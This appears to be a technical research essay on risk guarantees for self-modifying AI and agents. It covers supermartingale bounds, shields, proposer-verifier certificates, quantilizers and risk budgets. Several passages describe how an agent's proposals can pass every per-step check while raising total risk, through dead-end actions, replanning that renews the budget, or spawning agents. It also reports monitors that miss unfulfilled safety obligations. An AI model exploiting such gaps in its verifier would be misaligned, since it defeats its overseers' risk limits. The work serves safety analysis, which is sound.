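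Another objection was that flaws in different modifications share causes. The AI may have an underlying flaw that spoils some fraction of its modifications, and a run of good modifications is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw that ruins each modification with probability 10%, and that an AI without the flaw never goes wrong. After ten good modifications, the probability of the flaw falls to 26%, and after 100 to about one in 38,000. The chance that the AI ever fails is 50%, whether it makes a thousand modifications or a billion. A long safe history drives the risk of the next modification towards zero, so that risk has no fixed minimum above zero.

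The commenter who raised this point added that good results are weak evidence against rare flaws. If a flaw would ruin only one modification in a million, 100,000 good modifications lower the probability that it exists only from 50% to 47.5%. If it does exist, it would almost certainly ruin at least one of a billion modifications. The evidence also depends on noticing failures. An explosion at a plant is obvious, but an AI whose goals changed at its third modification might behave normally for a long time.

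This objection partly supports Yudkowsky's recommendation. A design based on proof deliberately makes every modification depend on the same axioms, so the modifications share a cause of failure and a billion are hardly riskier than one. The disagreement is over whether an AI built another way would also have only shared flaws, or would make new mistakes as well.

One commenter argued that the fourth or tenth generation of an AI might solve a problem its original designers missed, so we can't assume that a bug will persist through a billion modifications. Someone replied that if the bug is in the code that chooses the modifications, it may lead the AI to misidentify bugs and add more. Another doubted that the repairs would restore the right goal. Trial and error might well turn a messy program into an effective agent, but it gives no reason to expect one particular goal over another. The AI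 could learn what its designers intended, just as it could learn the mass of the Moon, without changing its goals.

Repair could greatly reduce the share of time the goals are corrupt and still leave failure almost certain. Suppose each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals and, if they are already corrupt, a one-in-a-thousand chance of restoring them. In the long run, the goals are corrupt only 0.1% of the time. But a billion modifications would still include about a thousand periods of corruption, each lasting about a thousand modifications. If one such period in a hundred led to irreversible harm, the run would almost certainly fail. Repair can help with failure, in the sense used here, only by preventing it.

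The number of modifications is also disputed. Sinick thought an AI was more likely to improve through a few large changes than through many small ones, just as someone who wanted longer arms would do better to grow new ones in a laboratory and attach them than to graft on slivers of tissue. If the total risk is limited to 1%, a thousand changes could each carry a risk of one in 100,000, which is a million times higher than 10⁻¹¹. Someone replied that many small improvements might be worth having, and that a design should handle them without a special rule. Steinhardt added that almost any learning is a form of self-modification. If every update counts as a modification, a billion is a modest number, although few updates would affect the part of the system that holds its goals.

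### A quantity that never rises in expectation

Steinhardt proposed another way to obtain a lasting guarantee. His first choice would be a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. A casino gambler's money, for example, may go up or down on any spin but doesn't grow on average. Steinhardt wanted a supermartingale that measures closeness to failure, so that a chance of moving away from failure offsets every chance of moving towards it. He thought this could limit the probability of failure over extremely long runs, even with substantial randomness at every step. He offered it as one example of a method other than mathematical logic.

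Another commenter asked which quantity Steinhardt had in mind, and Fallenstein supplied an illustration. Let X_t be the share of the universe's resources that a civilization controls at time t, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). If the share ever falls to 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilization finds a strategy under which its expected share at the next moment is never below its present share. Then at any later time t,

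P(X_t > 0) ≥ E[X_t] ≥ X_0

The first inequality holds because X_t is never more than 1, so its average can't exceed the chance that it is above zero. The second follows from the strategy. A civilization that starts with 99% of the resources therefore has at least a 99% chance of never losing everything.

As Steinhardt noted, Fallenstein's quantity is strictly speaking a *submartingale*, which never falls in expectation. The lost share, 1 − X_t, is the supermartingale. It starts at 1%, so the chance of ruin is at most 1%.

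In a simple version, the civilization starts at 99% and gains or loses one percentage point at each step on the toss of a fair coin. If it reaches 100%, it must stop taking risks, because no gain could offset a loss. The chance that it reaches 0% before 100% is exactly 1%. A union bound that used the same limit on risk at every step would be useless here, because a civilization at 1% has a 50% chance of ruin on the next toss.

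#### The bound on ever failing

The general argument uses a score V_t, calculated after each step, with V_0 as its value at the start. The score has to satisfy three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 when a failure happens.
- Before a failure, its expected next value is at most its present value: E[V_t | H_t, τ ≥ t] ≤ V_(t−1).

Now freeze the score at the moment of failure. A frozen score doesn't change, so the expected value after n steps is still at most V_0. In every run that has failed by then the score is at least 1, and in the others it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least the probability of having failed. Therefore

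P(τ ≤ n) ≤ V_0

The same bound holds for every n, so the probability of ever failing is also at most V_0. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, under which a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V_0 has at most a V_0/λ chance of ever reaching a level λ.

The verifier's risk account is a simple example. Each time the verifier accepts a certificate, it deducts that certificate's bound from the account. Let the score V_t be the balance until a failure occurs, and 1 afterwards. If the balance is b and the verifier accepts a certificate with bound δ, the expected next score is at most δ + (1 − δ)(b − δ), which is never above b. If the opening balance is 1%, the probability of ever failing is therefore at most 1%.

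In that account the balance only goes down. A general supermartingale may also go up after some observations, as long as it goes down enough after others. An agent may therefore take a risk if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks, which is the rule Steinhardt had in mind. Suppose the plant's score is 0.5%, and inspecting a valve carries a 0.1% chance of causing an explosion. For the inspection to be acceptable, the average score after a safe inspection must be at most (0.005 − 0.001) / 0.999, or about 0.4%, so the inspection must reduce later risk by about as much as the risk it carries. Steinhardt imagined a single function that combined the risk to humanity with the AI's information about the world and human wishes, and an agent that took only actions that would not raise the function's expected value.

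#### When the score may rise a little

Finding a score that never rises in expectation may be too hard. A weaker condition allows the expected score to rise by up to c at each step:

E[V_t | H_t, τ ≥ t] ≤ V_(t−1) + c

To get a bound for T steps, add c for each step still to come, so that the new score is V_t + c(T − t). Each step may raise the first term by c in expectation but lowers the second by exactly c, so the new score is a supermartingale. It starts at V_0 + cT, and hence

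P(τ ≤ T) ≤ V_0 + cT

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) describes conditions of this type, called c-martingales, as standard for finite horizons, while researchers use Ville's inequality for infinite ones. The union bound is a special case of the c-martingale bound. If the score is 0 before a failure and 1 after it, then V_0 is 0, c is the limit on the per-step risk, and the bound is cT. With c at 10⁻¹¹ and a billion steps, the bound is 1%, as in Yudkowsky's example.

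A better score can improve on that. At the plant, with V_0 at 0.5% and c at one in a hundred million, the bound is 0.87% after one year and 1.23% after two. With any positive c, the bound eventually grows too large to guarantee anything, but the guarantee lasts longer if the proposer can make c smaller.

### Whether the supermartingale solves the problem

Fallenstein was not convinced, because asking for a supermartingale seemed to restate the aim of avoiding an independent chance of failure at every step without showing how to achieve it.

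Fallenstein was right in a precise sense. For any fixed policy, let the score be the true probability of ever failing, given the history so far. That probability never rises in expectation, because today's figure is the average of tomorrow's possible figures. So a policy has a suitable score that starts at or below 1% if and only if its chance of ever failing is at most 1%. The supermartingale condition can't make a dangerous policy safe or get around the certain-failure proposition. If the risk at each step had a lower bound, and those bounds summed to infinity, the system would fail with probability 1 and no valid score could start below 1. In the coin-toss example, the civilization avoids certain failure because it almost always ends at 0% or 100%, and at 100% it stops risking anything.

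Steinhardt accepted that martingales might in some sense only rephrase the problem, but considered the new phrasing important because it suggests approaches. The split between proposer and verifier lends this view some support. Calculating the probability of failure over a billion steps may be hopeless, but if a proposer supplies a score, the verifier only has to check what happens in one step from each possible situation. Any function that satisfies the three conditions can serve as the score, even if it overstates the true risk.

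Yudkowsky objected that he couldn't see where to start, or where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that testing could supply them only if each new case were an independent draw from the same source as the tests, since otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered, correctly, that some statistical tests don't require independent, identically distributed data. Some of these rely on Ville's inequality. But such tests still require an assumption about what future cases have in common with past ones, which is harder to defend when an AI keeps changing itself and its surroundings.

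Steinhardt's own formulation relied on a probability distribution that people have good reason to think is well calibrated, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the true expected score can exceed the model's figure by up to c at each step, an exact supermartingale in the model guarantees only a bound of V_0 + cT in the world. For a billion steps, a starting score of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, the error per step must be at most 5 × 10⁻¹², which is even smaller than the risk per modification that Yudkowsky's argument allows. Errors in the model can therefore still accumulate over many steps, even when a supermartingale keeps the risks inside the model from doing so.

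### Reaching a region that the system never leaves

Wu and colleagues obtain a bound for an infinite run with a more concrete method. They study systems whose next state is a known, continuous function of the present state and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every step, which is unknown but has a known, limited range. Failure means leaving a bounded safe set.

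They first prove that some starting state gives a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a *robustly invariant* region, meaning one that no disturbance within the range can push the system out of. A system that starts in such a region never leaves it. The converse is the certain-failure proposition in a new setting. If there is no such region, then from every safe state some sequence of possible disturbances drives the system out. Because the safe set is bounded and the system is continuous, a fixed number of steps is enough, and the chance of leaving within that many steps is at least some fixed positive number. This holds for every successive block of steps, so the system is certain to leave eventually.

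This divides the task into two parts: find a robustly invariant region, and limit the risk of getting there. For the second part, Wu and colleagues construct a score that is positive only inside the safe set and should grow by a factor of at least γ at each step until the system reaches the region. Outside the region the score can't exceed some maximum H, so a system that starts with a score of β can't go on growing for long. It has to arrive within K steps, where K is log_γ(H/β), rounded down, plus one. If the required growth fails with probability at most ε at each step, then

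P(the system stays safe forever) ≥ (1 − ε)^K

The exponent K is the number of steps needed to reach the region, and the infinitely many steps after that add no risk. Suppose the score must grow by 10% per step and its maximum is 100 times the starting value. Then K is 49, and if ε is one in 10,000, the risk of ever leaving the safe set is at most about 0.49%.

The value of ε comes from samples of the disturbance, so the bound also has a confidence level. To keep the chance of a misleading sample at or below δ, the method needs (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples, where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the score. With ten coefficients, ε at 0.0001 and δ at one in a million, it needs about 476,000 samples. As in the finite-horizon method, δ counts only once, here for the whole infinite run.

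At the chemical plant, a robustly invariant region might be a cold, drained reactor. A backup policy that takes the plant there needs a risk budget only for the shutdown. Continued production would need a region of operating conditions from which no disturbance in the assumed range could start a runaway reaction. If a disturbance outside that range can occur even once in ten million steps, and can cause an explosion from anywhere in the region, the risk per step again has a lower bound above zero, and failure is certain in the end.

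The theorem also applies to a system whose response to each state is fixed in advance. The plant's verifier approves one valve movement at a time, and nobody knows what the proposer will suggest later. A movement that is harmless in itself can still take the plant out of the region where its future safety was guaranteed.

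## Certifying one action and certifying a whole policy

Owners who want to limit the risk of an explosion can state the limit in two ways. A *step-wise constraint* limits the probability of failure at each step, and a *whole-run constraint* limits the probability of failure at any step up to the horizon:

step-wise: h_t ≤ c_t at every step t, on every safe history

whole-run: R_T ≤ Δ

In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue that whole-run constraints are generally more meaningful than step-wise ones for a run of fixed length. Engineers often use step-wise constraints for runs with no fixed end, where, under mild assumptions, failure is certain to happen eventually and a whole-run limit cannot be met.

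A verifier that checks one action at a time enforces a step-wise constraint, which limits the risk of each action. Adding up these limits bounds the risk of the whole run, but only if the agent always has an action that meets the limit, and it may not always have one.

### A safe action that leaves only dangerous ones

Suppose the chemical plant is two steps from a planned shutdown, and the verifier accepts any action with at most a 1% risk of an immediate explosion. The agent can open the feed valve wide or keep the feed steady. Opening it wide is harmless at first but raises the pressure, so at the next step the agent must either vent the reactor or hold the pressure, and both are dangerous.

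| First action | Risk at step 1 | Options at step 2 | Lowest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the feed wide | 0 | Vent (10%) or hold (20%) | 10% |
| Keep the feed steady | 0.1% | Keep it steady (0.1%) | 0.2% |

The verifier accepts both first actions. A proposer that tries to maximize output will suggest opening the valve wide, with a correct certificate that the immediate risk is zero. At the second step the verifier refuses every action, but refusing doesn't lower the pressure, so the agent still has to act. Its best option has a 10% chance of blowing up the plant. Opening the valve wide therefore has a lower immediate risk than the other first action, but fifty times the total risk.

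A risk account wouldn't prevent this. Opening the valve uses none of the allowed risk, so the account still holds its full 1% when the agent needs 10%.

The certificate has to cover what happens after the action, and that depends on what the agent does next. So it has to name a policy π for the remaining steps and bound the *risk-to-go*, which is the probability of failure in the rest of the run under the current plan, given the history so far. If action a has an immediate risk of δ, then

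risk-to-go of a followed by π = δ + (1 − δ) · (average risk-to-go of π after surviving a)

For the steady feed this is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or just under 0.2%. For the open valve it is 0 + 1 × 0.10, or 10%, if the agent plans to vent. A verifier that compared these figures with a 1% limit would reject opening the valve.

### Keeping a certified backup available

To supply such a certificate, the proposer can show that a simple backup policy would still work after the action. It doesn't have to reveal a full plan, or even have one. Careful drivers follow a similar rule when they drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see. They only need to know that braking will work from wherever the car is next, not what the rest of the route is.

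If the backup is completely safe, the argument is an induction:

1. The backup is safe from the starting state.
2. The verifier accepts an action only if the action can't cause a failure and the backup is safe from every state that the action may lead to.
3. If the verifier refuses a proposal, the agent follows the backup, which is safe from the present state because of the check one step earlier.

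The agent therefore has a safe way to continue, however long it runs. Opening the feed valve wide fails the check in point 2, because no policy is safe once the pressure is high.

Few real backups are completely safe. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to cases where even the best policy carries some risk. They build a *shield*, a filter on the actions of an agent that learns by trial and error. For each state s they first compute β(s), an upper bound, as tight as they can make it, on the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state. The agent then carries a *safety level*, which is the failure probability it may still incur from its present state onward. The level starts at the owners' limit. With each action, the agent assigns a new level to every state it might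 reach next, under two rules:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the present level.
- The new level for a state s must be at least β(s).

The rule about the average makes the level a supermartingale. Since β is 1 in a failed state, the probability of ever failing is at most the starting level. The rule about β prevents the agent from satisfying the average rule by assigning an impossibly low level to a dangerous state. If the agent reached that state with such a level, it would have no permitted action.

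Suppose the agent's current level is 1%, and opening the valve raises the pressure only 5% of the time. The lowest achievable risk is 10% at high pressure and 0.1% at normal pressure. High pressure uses up at least 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, leaving 0.5% for the other 95% of cases. The agent can therefore assign normal pressure a level of up to about 0.53%, which is above the required 0.1%, so the shield allows the action. If the pressure rose 10% of the time, high pressure would use up the whole 1% and leave nothing for normal pressure, so the shield would block the action.

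In the allowed case, an unlucky agent continues at a level of 10%, ten times the owners' limit. The guarantee still holds for the run as seen from the start.

The bound β must also meet a condition that keeps the agent from getting stuck. From every state, some action must lead to states whose average β is no higher than the current state's β. This condition replaces the backup used in the simpler argument, because it ensures that at least one action always satisfies both rules.

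The standard method for computing β, value iteration, finds the lowest chance of failing within one step, then within two, and so on, so it underestimates the danger if it stops early. For a plant whose risk is one in a million at every step whatever action is taken, a thousand rounds give 0.1%, although the plant is certain to explode eventually. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use newer variants of the method that approach β from above. They write that an earlier probabilistic shield, by Jansen and colleagues (2020), had no formal guarantee and can violate the safety limit in practice. Their own guarantee requires a finite model with known probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that matters for safety.

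#### When a backup is only likely to exist

A verifier may be unable to check every state that an action could lead to, and may settle for showing that a backup exists in nearly all of them. Suppose each accepted action causes a failure with probability at most δ, and leads to a state without a certified backup with probability at most η. Suppose also that the backup, where it exists, fails with probability at most b over the rest of the run, and that the agent switches to it for good at the first refusal. Then

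R_T ≤ T(δ + η) + b

The induction fails at the first state without a backup, and the chance of reaching such a state adds up over the run just as the direct risk does. With δ and η both at one in a hundred million and b at 0.2%, the bound for the plant's 365,000 steps is 0.93%. If η is one in a million, the bound rises to about 37%. The guarantee that "nearly all states" have a backup therefore has to be almost as strict as the guarantee against an explosion.

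That 37% may be too high, because a state without a certified backup doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion. If the proposer can show that the risk-to-go from such states is at most 10%, the verifier can add 0.1η per step to the risk bound instead of η. The shield does this automatically through β.

An engineer can easily underestimate the backup's own figure, b, by averaging over ordinary days. Agents switch to a backup when something unusual has happened, such as a power cut that also weakens the cooling system, and the risk on those days may be far higher than the average. The bound requires b to hold in every covered state. If the agent can return to normal operation after using the backup, it may also incur the backup's risk many times. Twenty uses at 0.05% each would take up the owners' whole 1%.

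*ProSh* (2025) describes a shield for agents that start without a model of their environment. It also attaches a risk budget to each state, but its two rules hold only approximately: the expected budget after a step equals the budget before it, and from each state some policy keeps the expected cost within the budget. If the expected budget is off by up to c at each step, the error could add up to cT over a run, as it does for a score that may rise a little at each step. The budget covers discounted costs, which reduces the weight of late errors but also of late explosions.

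### Failing by leaving something out

An agent can also fail without taking any action that a checker would reject. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that leave out a safety measure the task requires, which the paper calls an unfulfilled *obligation*. For example, an agent may have good reason to use a secret key but fail to delete it afterwards.

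They examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark of real programming tasks with separate tests for function and security, and included only runs that produced working solutions. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% included a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A run could count in both groups. Another language model assigned the labels, so the percentages are approximate.

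In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. It stopped once the functional tests passed, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old cookie could still let somebody in.

The certificate for each edit could have been correct here, because no break-in happens while the agent is editing. The danger comes after its last action. To catch it, the verifier has to set the horizon beyond the end of the agent's work and treat stopping as an action that also needs a certificate. By the backup argument, doing nothing more must then be a safe policy. It isn't safe if old cookies still work or a key is still in a file, so the verifier would require the agent to finish the job before stopping.

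This requires a world model that keeps track of unfinished duties, and current monitors do that badly. Feng and colleagues tested 14 language models on 240 recorded runs, half of which ended with unmet obligations. The best model found 48.97% of the missing actions, and no model produced a fully correct list in more than 10% of the runs with unmet obligations. Three models built specifically to guard agents found at most 5.60% of the missing actions. Five of the stronger models did worse on longer runs. They found 42.82% of the missing actions on average when no more than four actions followed the one that created the earliest obligation, and 25.48% when more than 16 did.

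Training helped a small model find more of the missing actions, and after 40,000 synthetic runs it found 57.52% of them. When it advised a coding agent the first time the agent tried to stop, the share of 186 tasks solved both correctly and securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Simply asking the agent to recheck its work raised the share to 8.1%. A check at the end is worth having, but a monitor that overlooks about 42% of the missing actions can't support a bound anywhere near 1%.

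### Why a whole-run limit makes the past matter

An engineer who adopts a whole-run constraint still has to find the best policy that satisfies it. The usual tool is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and calculates, for each state, the lowest expected cost of the rest of the run. It assumes that the present state contains everything that matters for the future.

Under a constraint on the whole run, the current state may not contain enough information to choose the best action, because that choice can depend on the past. Imagine two vehicles at the same spot beside a restricted area, both with a limit on the chance of ever entering it. One has already driven through the area, so its run counts as a failure whether or not it crosses again, and its most efficient choice is to cut through. The other has not entered the area and should perhaps go round.

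Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 if the initial state is safe and changes permanently to 0 if the system ever leaves the safe set. With this bit, the state again contains everything that matters. An explosion at the chemical plant is plain to see, so the state already includes the bit. The bit has to be added for failures that leave no lasting trace, such as a toxic release that has since dispersed.

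The method replaces the limit with a price. Let λ be a reward for finishing the run without a failure. With x for the state, b for the bit, u for an action and ℓ for the costs, the calculation is

J_T(x, b) = ℓ_T(x) − λb

J_t(x, b) = the minimum over u of { ℓ_t(x, u) + E[J_(t+1)(next x, next b)] }

For each λ, this produces a deterministic policy that depends only on the time, the state and the bit. A higher λ makes the policy safer but usually worse on its main objective. A computer can search for the lowest λ that meets the safety requirement by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

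The lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement is often a random mixture of two deterministic policies, one slightly too risky and one safer than necessary. If the requirement is a 90% chance of staying safe and the two policies achieve 88% and 96%, the controller picks the safer one with probability 25%, because 0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 88% = 90%. It makes this choice once, before the run, and follows the chosen policy throughout.

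That is sensible for someone who operates thousands of identical machines, but less so for the owners of a single plant. In three runs out of four they would be following a policy known to be below the requirement, and the guarantee would hold only before the draw. They could instead pay more to use the 96% policy.

#### Comparison with the union bound

Schmid and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that adds up the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at each step. Their first test used a simulated unicycle that moves for 20 steps under random disturbances and is penalized more the farther it is from a target. With both policies tuned to a 90% chance of staying safe, the average penalty was 7,260 for the new method and 7,580 for the old one.

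The gap was much wider when the unsafe area was in the middle of the map, where costs are lowest. For a guaranteed 60% chance of safety, the new method's cost was 4,122 and the old method's was 5,822. For a guaranteed 10% chance, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the gap at 10% comes from using the union bound to assess the finished policy. With an exact assessment, the old method's cost fell to 3,330.

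The old method can even select the more dangerous of two policies. Schmid and colleagues describe a three-step run in which one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying so, while another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. Summed over the three steps, the unsafe probabilities are 0.3 for the safer policy and 0.2 for the more dangerous one. If the policies perform equally well otherwise, the old method will select the more dangerous one, however heavily it penalizes unsafe states. The extra bit avoids this by ensuring that the method penalizes a failure only once.

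These tests use failure limits between 10% and 90%, far above what a chemical plant's owners would accept. At a limit of 1%, the union bound is usually close to exact, so the gain may be small unless failures last for many steps.

#### Deliberate failure

Schmid and colleagues call the behavior of the optimal policies "controversial". Once the unicycle has entered the restricted area, the optimal policy takes the route that minimizes its objective function, whether or not that route leaves the area, because leaving can no longer make the trajectory safe.

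Their other example is a fishery. The aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 steps, with at least a 75% chance that the stock never falls below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovers. The optimal policy catches 130.13 units on average. When the stock comes close to collapse, the policy tends to catch whatever remains, so it uses up its permitted 25% of failures in the runs where saving the fish would mean giving up the most catch. The policy based on the union bound catches 121.69 units and behaves no better. It protects the stock until near the end, when few steps remain in which to incur a penalty, and then fishes it to collapse.

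Neither policy breaks its rule. A whole-run constraint limits how often failure happens, whether the failure is accidental or deliberate. Suppose a heat exchanger at the plant cracks in one year out of 200, and the only safe response is to close for months. If the cost function includes lost production but not the explosion, the lowest-cost policy under a 1% limit may be to keep running in those years and let the plant explode, since this happens in only 0.5% of all years.

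Schmid and colleagues consider their formulation suited to systems that people reset and rerun indefinitely, and in which a constraint no longer matters once it has been violated. An irreversible disaster doesn't fit that description. One fix is to include the harm in the cost function, weighted heavily enough that deliberate failure is never the agent's best option. Another is to keep a step-wise limit as well. A limit of one in a million on every safe history rules out a planned explosion, because the agent would have to exceed it to carry out the plan. The owners have reason to want both limits, since a whole-run limit controls the total risk and a step-wise limit stops the agent from concentrating that risk where it is convenient.

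### Quantilizers, applied once or at every step

The difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy also matters for agents without certificates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, for an agent she calls a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a human operator might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best 10% when q is 0.1).

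Discarding the other 90% and rescaling what remains can make an action at most ten times as likely as before. In general the factor is 1/q. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody can specify the harm. The same bound applies to the probability of failure, so if the operators' choice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same protection achieves a higher expected utility.

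In a run of several steps, the agent can apply this rule to whole policies or to single actions. If it ranks whole policies and picks once from the top fraction q, the factor is still 1/q. If it picks from the top fraction at each of T steps, each step can multiply the probability of a sequence by 1/q, so the factor for the whole run can reach 1/q^T. With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the factor is 10 when the agent picks a policy once and up to 10 billion when it picks an action at every step.

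The larger factor can actually occur. Suppose human operators open the feed valve wide on a random 10% of steps, and the reactor explodes only if the valve is wide open for ten steps in a row. In a ten-step run, the operators cause an explosion with a probability of one in ten billion. Suppose also that opening the valve wide always ranks highest, because it gives the most output. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses at each step will open the valve wide every time and is certain to cause an explosion. One that chooses among whole ten-step policies will cause an explosion with a probability of at most one in a billion.

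The operators take each of those ten actions quite often, but they almost never produce the combination, which was what made the actions dangerous. An agent choosing step by step could keep the factor for the whole run at 10, but q would have to be about 0.79 for ten steps. For the plant's 365,000 steps, the agent could discard only the worst six actions in a million at each step, so it would hardly differ from the operators.

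The factor remains 1/q if the total harm from a run is a sum of harms that each depend on only one step's action. This assumption is risky. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the decisions as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. If the file is malicious software, running it could be catastrophic, even though a random trader would make each trade with probability 1/2. Quantilizing each step independently would not in practice produce such a file, but checking the probability of each trade would not rule it out.

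Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a version for Markov decision processes, which are models where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a penalty attached to states, so that the harm of a run is a weighted sum over the states it visits. Let Z_π(s) be the weighted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and Z_σ(s) the share for a trusted policy σ. The best policy then maximizes

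average reward under π − η · (the largest value of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s) over all states s)

where η sets how much weight to give to hidden harm. The ratio plays the part of 1/q. Because it compares how often the two policies visit each state, and not how likely they are to produce each sequence of actions, it doesn't have to grow as 1/q^T. Kosoy showed that the best policy needs to know only the present state and the time. If later steps count for less by a constant factor, it doesn't need the time either, and a computer can find it in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

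The ratio again depends on what the state includes. If the state records only the valve's position, a policy that always opens the valve wide spends ten times as much time in the "wide open" state as the operators do, so the ratio is 10, and the calculation doesn't account for the approaching explosion. If the state also counts how many steps in a row the valve has been open, any policy that often reaches a count of ten has a very large ratio, because the operators almost never do.

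Quantilizing also requires the trusted distribution's risk to be low enough that a multiple of it is still acceptable. MIRI notes that the method does poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Operators may then accept some risk of disaster because an equal chance of great benefit outweighs it, but a quantilizer could increase the risk tenfold without increasing the benefit as much.

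### What a policy certificate costs

A certificate for a whole policy covers dead ends, failures to take required actions, and harmful combinations of individually harmless actions, provided that the world model includes them. It can also give a much tighter bound than the sum of the per-step bounds, as in the example of the plant whose only danger is a possible manufacturing flaw.

A certificate for a whole policy can be very large because it has to cover every possible history. If the sensors can give ten different readings at each step, a ten-step policy has to cover about 11 billion histories. Using a state that summarizes the history reduces the work, but not always by enough. To solve the unicycle problem, Schmid and colleagues divided a flat map into 2,500 cells and allowed eight directions of travel. Ten sensors with 50 levels each would require nearly 10^17 cells.

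Engineers can instead run the policy many times and certify it statistically. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do this without a model of the environment's probabilities. They label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, which lets them handle conditions that can't be checked from any single state, such as a vehicle's average speed over a stretch of road. They use the sampled trajectories to derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, at a chosen confidence level. They then generate new situations from the region where the two bounds differ and train the agent further on them.

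The result applies to one policy in one setting. Prashant and Easwaran assume that trajectories in deployment follow the same distribution as the ones they sampled, and that every starting state is safe. Further training changes the policy, so the bounds must be recomputed. At the plant, a proposer that improved every week would need a new policy certificate every week, whereas an action certificate stays valid however the proposer changes.

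The backup arrangement keeps much of this advantage. Only the backup policy needs a certificate, and it can be short, simple and the same all year, while the proposer can suggest anything that leaves the backup usable. But the verifier will reject good plans that pass through states the backup can't handle. A plan to run the reactor hot for an hour and then cool it in a clever way may be safer than the usual routine, but the verifier won't let the agent start it if the standard shutdown doesn't work at that temperature.

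Certifying the ingenious plan as a whole would solve that problem but commit the agent to its responses in advance. A policy certified in January can respond to June's sensor readings, but only in ways already worked out in January. The certificate doesn't cover a better response the agent thinks of in June.

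## Checking again after new observations

If the agent finds a better plan in June, the proposer can submit it and the verifier can check it. It is not enough to check that the new plan's total risk is at most 1%, the limit the owners set in January. If the verifier allows a fresh 1% every time the agent replans, the plant's accumulated risk can exceed that limit.

Suppose the agent will run the chemical plant for 100 steps. At the first step, the proposer submits a complete plan: run the reactor hard for one step, with a 1% risk of an explosion, then shut it down for good, with no risk. The total is 1%, so the verifier accepts. The agent runs the reactor hard and nothing happens. Before the shutdown begins, the proposer submits the same plan for the remaining 99 steps. The total is again 1%, and the verifier accepts again. The agent never gets as far as the shutdown, and over 100 steps the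 chance of an explosion is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Every certificate was correct and every check passed. But each certificate covered a plan that the agent dropped after its first action.

The error remains if the proposer doesn't concentrate the risk in this way. Suppose each new plan spreads its 1% risk evenly over the remaining steps. The agent then takes 1/365,000 of the 1% at the first step of the year, a tenth of it when ten steps are left, and all of it at the last step. The chance of an explosion during the year is about 12.5%.

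An agent can also renew its budget by delegating. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) studies language-model agents that create further agents, some of which receive the authority to do something irreversible. In a simplified model, each agent with this authority independently causes a catastrophe with probability p, and passes the authority on to R new agents on average. If p is one in a million and the number of new agents follows a Poisson distribution, the risk for the whole family of agents is about one in 100,000 when R is 0.9, about 0.14% when R is 1, and about 58% when R is 1.5. In the last case, making each agent safer hardly helps, because the family has a 58% chance of growing forever. Wang proposes a single budget that agents can divide but not copy. The verifier deducts from it only when an agent receives authority to act, so agents that only explore ideas in a sealed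 environment use none.

### How risk-to-go changes during a run

To check a new plan properly, the verifier has to keep track of the risk-to-go, the probability of failure in the rest of the run. Write ρ_t for its value after step t:

ρ_t = P(τ ≤ T | H_(t+1), π)

Once a failure has happened, ρ_t is 1. If the model is correct and the policy π stays the same, the risk-to-go may rise or fall with each observation, but on average it stays where it is:

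E[ρ_(t+1) | H_(t+1)] = ρ_t

As before, the current risk is the average of the possible risks after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a plan made in January has a 1% risk, and a spring inspection has a 20% chance of finding a worn pump. The risk-to-go will be 4.2% if the pump is worn and 0.2% if it is sound. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4.2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 1%.

*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) proves the equivalent statement for the probability of completing a mission safely. The average has to include missions that have already failed. Among missions still running, the average remaining risk tends to fall because they have already survived part of the danger.

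By Ville's inequality, if a run starts with a certified risk of p, the probability that its risk-to-go ever reaches λ is at most p/λ. If p is 0.1% and λ is 10%, this probability is at most 1%. The reason is that at least a tenth of the runs whose risk-to-go ever reaches 10% fail. If runs that reach 10% made up more than 1% of all runs, more than 0.1% of all runs would fail, which contradicts the certificate.

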